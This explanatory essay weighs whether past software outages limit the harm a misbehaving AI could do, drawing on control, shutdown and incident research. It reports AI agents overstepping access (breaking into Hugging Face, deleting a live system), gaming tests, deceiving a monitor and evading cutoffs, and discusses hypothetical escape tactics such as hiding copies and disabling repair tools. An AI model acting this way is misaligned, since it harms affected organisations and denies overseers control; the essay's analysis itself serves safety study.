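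*NSA's Classified Network Was Disrupted. What Does That Mean for National Security?* (Ventura, 2026) quotes a description of the network failure as a "temporary degradation". The failure lasted three days, and the agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the network was working again on the Wednesday, but that managers staggered arrivals because logging in put the most strain on it. Engineers can also stagger retries to keep them from flooding a system.

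The failure apparently did not stop the agency's main work. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, cites two people who said the failure had not harmed intelligence operations at the agency's site in Georgia or its support for the president's trip to Asia. An intelligence agency would be reluctant to admit such harm, but no report has contradicted their account.

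AI could have contributed without having access to the NSA's network. Researchers had recently used AI to find serious flaws in PHP. Once a flaw is known, attackers can exploit it, so organisations hurry to install the fix and have less time to test it. A poorly tested fix can stop the system from working.

As an invented example, suppose an agency has 2,000 servers and installs five urgent patches on each every year, and one installation in 1,000 leaves a server unable to restart. That is ten failures a year. If AI finds so many more flaws that the number of patches triples, there will be 30 failures, even though each patch is as safe as before. If shorter testing also triples the failure rate, there will be 90. Many organisations would install the same patch in the same week, so their outages could cluster even if none caused another.

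There is good evidence that patching caused the NSA failure and that AI had helped find flaws in PHP, but Matishak reported that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw that this patch was meant to fix. The agency said the network went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance", which sounds less hurried, though staff could have installed an urgent patch during maintenance they had already scheduled.

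Experts disagree about how much AI matters. Liz Fong-Jones, the Honeycomb engineer, told Walker that the November outages were cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and had nothing to do with writing or releasing code with AI. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, thinks organisations are running complex systems faster and more cheaply while cutting out tests and cross-checks. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them, which would leave defenders short of good patches.

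These views conflict less than they seem to, because Fong-Jones is mostly explaining how a small fault becomes a large outage, and Woods why nobody catches the fault beforehand. AI could make a fault more likely without changing how it spreads. Fong-Jones also remarked that "no one notices when things go right". A patch that prevents an attack leaves no outage to count, so a list of failed patches cannot show whether using AI to find flaws has caused more outages than it has prevented.

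### Small outages, unevenly reported

The frequency of incidents like these is hard to estimate, because most of the known cases came to light in different ways. Amazon's employees talked to a newspaper, and AISI noticed strange traffic. Hugging Face reported an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic did not find one January incident until August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A small company without such records might never find a similar case, and one with customers to reassure might never report it.

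METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, so the 44 incidents are not all outages or break-ins. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically.

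Rates from tests also vary widely with the conditions. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs at AISI. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents involving six runs, or roughly one run in 23,500, but that search covered several models and probably many runs that never reached the Internet. The AISI rate is less certain than it looks because the runs were not independent, as some agents found what earlier ones had left for them. Neither rate applies to an agent doing office work with normal safeguards on.

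The evidence on harm is clearer. As of early December 2026, none of these reports describes an injury or death that an AI agent caused. Comparing the agents' outages with two ordinary ones suggests why:

| Outage | Length | What people lost | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kiro, December 2025** | 13 hours | Cost reports in one Amazon region | None |
| **PocketOS, April 2026** | 30 hours | Bookings and records at rental businesses | None |
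| **Amazon, October 2025** | About 14.5 hours | Online services at many organisations | None established |
| **Optus, September 2025** | About 14 hours | Emergency calls for 455 people | Police link two |

The agents' outages were not especially short, but they did little physical harm because few people depended on the systems that failed, and those who did could usually wait. This may be partly because companies are cautious and try agents first where mistakes matter least. If so, the harm so far is weak evidence of what would happen if companies gave agents the same permissions over an emergency phone network.

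## What carries over from outages to a misbehaving AI

The outages that AI agents have caused were small, and the largest outages had little or nothing to do with AI. Getting from these two facts to a view about what a misbehaving AI could do takes an argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software faults alone have disabled millions of machines, and some have contributed to deaths.
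2. Particular conditions limited the harm. For example, CrowdStrike's faulty file did not react when engineers started deleting it.
3. A misbehaving AI could remove some of these conditions.
4. Past outages therefore do not set an upper limit on the harm a misbehaving AI could do.

The first premise is well supported if read as two separate facts. CrowdStrike's file crashed about 8.5 million machines, but nobody has a reliable count of any deaths. Police have linked two deaths to the Optus fault, which blocked emergency calls from 455 people. No known fault has been both as widespread as CrowdStrike's and as harmful per user as Optus's.

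The conclusion also does not imply that great harm is likely. A town's highest recorded flood stops being a safe upper limit on future floods once somebody builds a dam upstream, even if the dam never bursts.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, and whether it holds depends on how the AI misbehaves. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. An accident stops once people break the connections that sustain it, whereas an adversary adapts and works against the response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make a similar distinction. They argue that AI systems would still malfunction occasionally even if developers could give them exactly the intended aims.

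### Six conditions that limited past outages

| Condition | An AI that blunders | An AI pursuing an aim |
|---|---|---|
| **The fault does not adapt** | Mostly holds, though an agent may make things worse by trying to repair its mistake | Fails, because the AI can change its methods as people respond |
| **People soon find the source** | Usually holds if the system logs the agent's actions | Doubtful, because the AI may hide or make someone else look responsible |
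| **A fix exists** | Usually holds, unless the AI has destroyed the only copy of some data | Partly holds; people can repair each fault, but the AI may cause another |
| **Repair tools still work** | Usually holds, but only by luck | Doubtful, because the AI has a reason to disable them first |
| **Nobody times or combines failures** | Mostly holds, unless many copies make the same mistake | Fails if the AI has access to enough systems |
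| **Fallbacks hold** | Holds for short failures if staff have practised | Weaker, because the AI may prolong the failure or attack digital fallbacks too |

Not every outage has met all of these conditions. Rogers lost some of its repair tools in 2022, and Optus took more than 13 hours to recognise its fault. But both outages still met the other conditions, which limited the harm.

The two columns can overlap. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test and had no apparent aim of hurting anyone. Yet when staff closed one of their routes to the Internet, the agents were back online within days. An AI with no hostile aim can still adapt when people get in the way of what it is trying to do.

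Knowing the source of an attack matters more to some responders than to others. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers during a fictional cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China was responsible, but wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks if an AI was acting alone. They could not do both, and they learned that AI agents were responsible only after a week had passed in the scenario. The exercises show why uncertainty about an attack's source could delay governments, though not how likely such an attack is. Engineers may need to know less, since Hugging Face stopped its intruders before it knew who they were.

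A fix for a misbehaving AI may also not last. CrowdStrike's faulty file stayed deleted once customers had deleted it, but Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore networks before they have removed a hostile AI, the original problem may return. In one of his examples, an AI hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that reassembles it when the news suggests that restrictions are ending. He acknowledges that running an AI this way might be extremely slow, and no AI is known to have done it. In a modest real parallel, some agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

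Timing could matter more than any single fault. Suppose two phone networks each fail for ten hours a year, at random and independently. Both will be down together for about 41 seconds a year on average, so someone with a phone on each network can nearly always call an ambulance. If an attacker makes the outages coincide, each network is still down for only ten hours a year, but that person can't call for all ten hours, nearly 900 times as long as before.

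Fallbacks that do not use software are the hardest for an AI to remove. It cannot reprogram the spring in a relief valve or the water stored in a tower. But it might be able to make a failure last until the tower is empty. Most fallbacks in past outages had to work for only hours or days.

### Many copies of one model

Developers can run thousands of copies of the same AI model, so a weakness in the model can appear in many organisations at once. This is a common-mode failure, and it can be hard to see in advance.

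Suppose 1,000 companies each employ an engineer who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain serious mistake on any given day. On average, one company fails each day, and its customers can go to one of the others. Now suppose all 1,000 companies replace the engineer with the same AI model, which makes the mistake just as rarely but makes it at every company at once. A company that compared the engineer with the model would find them equally reliable, and the average would still be one failure a day. But all 1,000 companies would now fail together, about once every 1,000 days, with no failures in between.

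Real copies behave less uniformly than this, because they receive different instructions and their behavior is partly random. Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs at the AI Security Institute, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But if even a fifth of the copies made the mistake on the same day, 200 companies would fail at once.

The shared component may be something the AI model depends on rather than the model itself. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, points out that AI systems also depend on data, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. Tampering with one of these can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. In the review's example, an electricity company uses an AI assistant that looks things up in manuals and supplier notices. An attacker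 alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation. A tired, rushed operator accepts it, and other automated tools reuse the same wrong information. The AI has no access to the grid and no aim of its own. If neighbouring companies used the same assistant and documents, they could receive the same bad advice during the same emergency.

Using a second AI to check the first helps less if both miss the same problems. Anthropic's monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were not real.

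One advantage of identical copies is that a developer can simultaneously correct all the copies it runs, while 1,000 engineers would each need retraining. This does not work for copies that other people have downloaded or that an AI has installed elsewhere.

### Robots that accept remote updates

Most of the machines in past outages could not move. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what happens as driverless vehicles, drones and household robots become common. They warn that a sophisticated attacker, possibly a state or an AI, might exploit a weakness that many robots share, and that capable robots could be "one software update or hack away" from following the attacker's orders. In their worst scenarios, robots carry explosives to fuel tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block the roads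 that emergency services need.

The dangerous software on the Boeing 737 MAX did nothing until a sensor failed, so regulators were able to ground the fleet after two crashes. A malicious remote update could give every machine both the flaw and the trigger, with no early crash to warn regulators.

Among other precautions, Vermeer and colleagues suggest letting robots install updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack a robot while it is working. It would not make it harder to send a bad update through the manufacturer's own channel, which is how NotPetya reached its first victims, but it would slow such an update down. If each robot charged once a day, at times spread evenly over 24 hours, and the manufacturer withdrew a bad update after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did, only about 5% of the robots would have installed it.

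Another precaution is to give robots a safe way to stop. A floor-cleaning robot can halt where it is, but a drone has to come down somewhere. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then important infrastructure, and then go to a place where it can wait for repair. They also recommend giving robots no more speed, strength or computing power than their job requires, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid.

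The abilities that make a robot dangerous are often the ones that make it useful, so these limits have drawbacks. Vermeer and colleagues doubt that any broad restriction would avoid economic costs, and they expect bans to be hard to enforce. They also point out that if robots take over repair work, there may be too few trained people to restore services after an attack. Their scenarios involve future robots with much more general abilities, so they are a reason to design those robots carefully, not an estimate of what today's robots could do.

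### The access an AI would need

CrowdStrike's customers had already let it update the 8.5 million computers that crashed, so it did not have to break into them. L3Harris was likewise working on a network that it ran for the FAA. An AI without such access would have to gain it first, and that may be the hardest step. Anyone who treats these outages as examples of what an AI could do is assuming that the AI already has this access.

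This is a strong objection. When Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test, 15 outside systems installed it. CrowdStrike's file crashed more than 500,000 times as many machines.

But people may simply give AI the access. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in more important settings, with wider permissions and less human oversight. They think this will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access for a malfunction or a bad aim to cause a loss of control. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities. Still, Amazon's Kiro provided a small example of what they describe when it deleted a live system using an engineer's permissions. If a security company let an AI agent write and release its updates, the agent would have access to the update channel without breaking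 in.

A second reply is that AI agents have sometimes gained access that nobody gave them, as at Hugging Face. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Meta and Frontier Security, which was using a model from Moonshot AI, also disclosed possible rogue behaviour. The problem therefore does not seem to be limited to one developer's models.

Neither reply shows that an AI could soon control an update channel as large as CrowdStrike's. But the objection is reassuring only while people keep AIs from having that access. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions its task requires. Thapa and colleagues recommend *bounded deployment*, which means isolating an AI system, making its actions reversible and requiring human approval for some of them. Either precaution might have saved PocketOS's backups.

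### Why attackers have killed so few people

Hostile states and criminal gangs have had the motive and skill to attack computers for decades, yet few people are known to have died as a result. The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 caused no known deaths, and one death is confirmed from the attack on the laboratory company Synnovis. Even the statistical estimate of deaths from attacks on American hospitals is only about one Medicare patient a month. If it were easy to kill large numbers of people through computers, somebody would probably have done it by now.

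Part of the explanation may be that attackers hold back. Ransomware gangs want their victims to survive and pay, and governments fear retaliation. An AI might not have these reasons for restraint. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, is sceptical of AI doom scenarios but concedes that the threat of arrest would probably not deter an AI the way it deters people: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers."

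However, an AI might also hold back because causing a long national blackout could disable it. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks and electricity among the things an AI would need to keep operating on a global scale. This dependence protects people only from an AI that foresees the consequences of its actions. OpenAI's agents, for example, crashed a service they needed.

Attackers also face technical barriers. Rohlf writes that self-spreading programs, or *worms*, have become less common since the 2010s because companies install fixes sooner, computers on the Internet are more varied, and attackers who find a valuable flaw often prefer to use it quietly. NotPetya and WannaCry both relied on the same Windows flaw, which attackers could exploit reliably only on older versions. An AI with different aims might not care about staying quiet, but faster fixes and more varied computers would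 hinder it too.

Some of Rohlf's other reassurances are out of date. He wrote that no AI model could find and exploit software flaws well enough to spread by itself. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, though they did not spread across the Internet like a worm.

The small number of deaths is therefore good evidence that a typical cyberattack kills few people, but weaker evidence about how many people an attacker that does not want money and cannot go to prison would kill.

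### Defenders have AI too

AI also helps the people who protect computers. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) says banks already use AI to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds and email companies use it to catch fraudulent messages. Rohlf expects defenders to gain much more from AI than attackers will, because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems first. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since an AI model helped it analyse the intrusion in hours instead of days.

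Speed is a particular advantage, since an automatic check could have stopped even PocketOS's nine-second deletion.

Even after an AI finds a flaw and writes a fix, a hospital is not protected until somebody updates its computers. A hurried update can itself cause an outage, as a patch apparently did at the National Security Agency. An attacker may need only one machine that nobody has updated. Defenders' tools can also fail at a bad moment, as happened with the commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried first.

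Which side will gain more overall is hard to say and probably differs between organisations. A large bank can test and install fixes quickly. That is probably harder for Braham, the Minnesota town where attackers shut down the water plant, because it has only two public works employees.

### Widespread failure is not extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a worldwide failure of essential services would not by itself amount to human extinction. People live in many places and conditions, and some would adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why adaptation, outside help and rebuilding would all fail. The same applies to predictions that civilisation would collapse for good or that people would permanently lose their influence over the future.

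This seems right, and outages provide no such explanation. A scale from Stix and colleagues helps separate the claims. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and *strict* loss of control means extinction. Kiro's deletion was at most a deviation. Outages show how much people depend on computers, which makes bounded loss of control easier to imagine, but they provide no example of strict loss of control.

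However, an AI can cause serious harm without taking over anything. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control when an AI disrupts what they rely on, even if the AI gains no control itself and is far less capable than a superintelligence. If an AI agent accidentally disabled a region's ambulance dispatch for a week, the region would lose control of an important service without anyone else gaining it.

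### The cost of shutting down networks to stop an AI

Switching off an AI is easy when it runs on a few known computers. The AI Security Institute stopped all its test runs within an hour of noticing strange network traffic. Switching it off becomes harder as the AI spreads or as more people come to depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may have the right to turn off an AI and still hesitate, because it has no other way to run an essential service. An AI in that position would not need to resist being switched off, since the people who depended on it would have their own reasons to keep it running.

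Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much disruption they cause. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next shut down parts of the network or whole regions of cloud computing. The most extreme cut off electricity and production. That would probably harm billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care, so he would reserve it for cases where the alternative was even worse.

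Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks whether the United States could act alone against a dangerous AI that had copied itself around the world. One option is to shut down the Internet, which has no single off switch:

- *The address directory.* Computers find websites through a directory that depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could also use numerical addresses directly.
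- *Cables and exchanges.* Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, along with important undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

Vermeer also examines the option of exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics. Covering the mainland United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings might shield the data centres, and other countries might think a nuclear war had begun.

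Shutting down the Internet to remove a misbehaving AI would cost roughly $58 billion a day if it cut the world's daily output of about $290 billion by a fifth. That is nearly six times the White House's estimate of all the damage from NotPetya. A shutdown would also cause the kinds of physical harm that outages do, and the people trying to remove the AI would have trouble reaching one another, as Rogers's engineers did in 2022. Vermeer warns that some ways of removing an AI could do more harm than the AI itself.

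Participants in the RAND exercises wanted more selective options, such as shutting down only the most dangerous robots and control systems. They doubted that the US government could do this, and they did not know what side effects their emergency measures would have.

Gruetzemacher recommends handling accidents with automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the ones that halt stock trading. He thinks they are generally unsuitable for the most extreme shutdowns, where a false alarm would be a catastrophe. He also argues that reserves of food and medicine and backup power would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one. These preparations would also help in an ordinary outage, so they are worth having even if no AI ever has to be stopped this way.

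### The outages that nobody could have recorded

In every large outage on record, engineers eventually repaired the computers. If an outage had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to study it, so the record could not include one, however likely such outages were. This is an example of *selection bias*, in which the way people gather evidence leaves out some possible results.

Suppose that in one world people can recover from every large outage, and that in another, each outage has a 1% chance of killing everyone. People in the second world have about a 60% chance of surviving 50 outages. If they do, they will have seen 50 recoveries, just like people in the first world. Their survival is only weak evidence about which world they live in, because it was more likely than not in both.

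This argument applies fully only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. If a software fault had killed a million people, or left a country without electricity for a year, the rest of the world would know, so the absence of any such case is evidence that these disasters have been rare. If unrecoverable outages were common, we would also expect many near misses that took years to repair, but even Maersk, which had to rebuild almost everything, needed about three months at most.

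The evidence is limited because there have been few large outages. If 50 have occurred and none became a national catastrophe, the true rate of such catastrophes could still be as high as about 6% per outage (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that humanity's survival of past disasters does not guarantee recovery from future ones or make permanent loss inevitable.

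A milder selection bias affects the evidence from companies. Maersk and CrowdStrike survived and published accounts of what went wrong. A small firm that lost all its data might have closed without publishing anything, so recovery probably looks easier in post-mortems than it usually is.

Even a complete list of past outages would contain little evidence about how long recovery takes when the cause of an outage is trying to prevent recovery, because most of the faults on the list could not react to the people repairing them.
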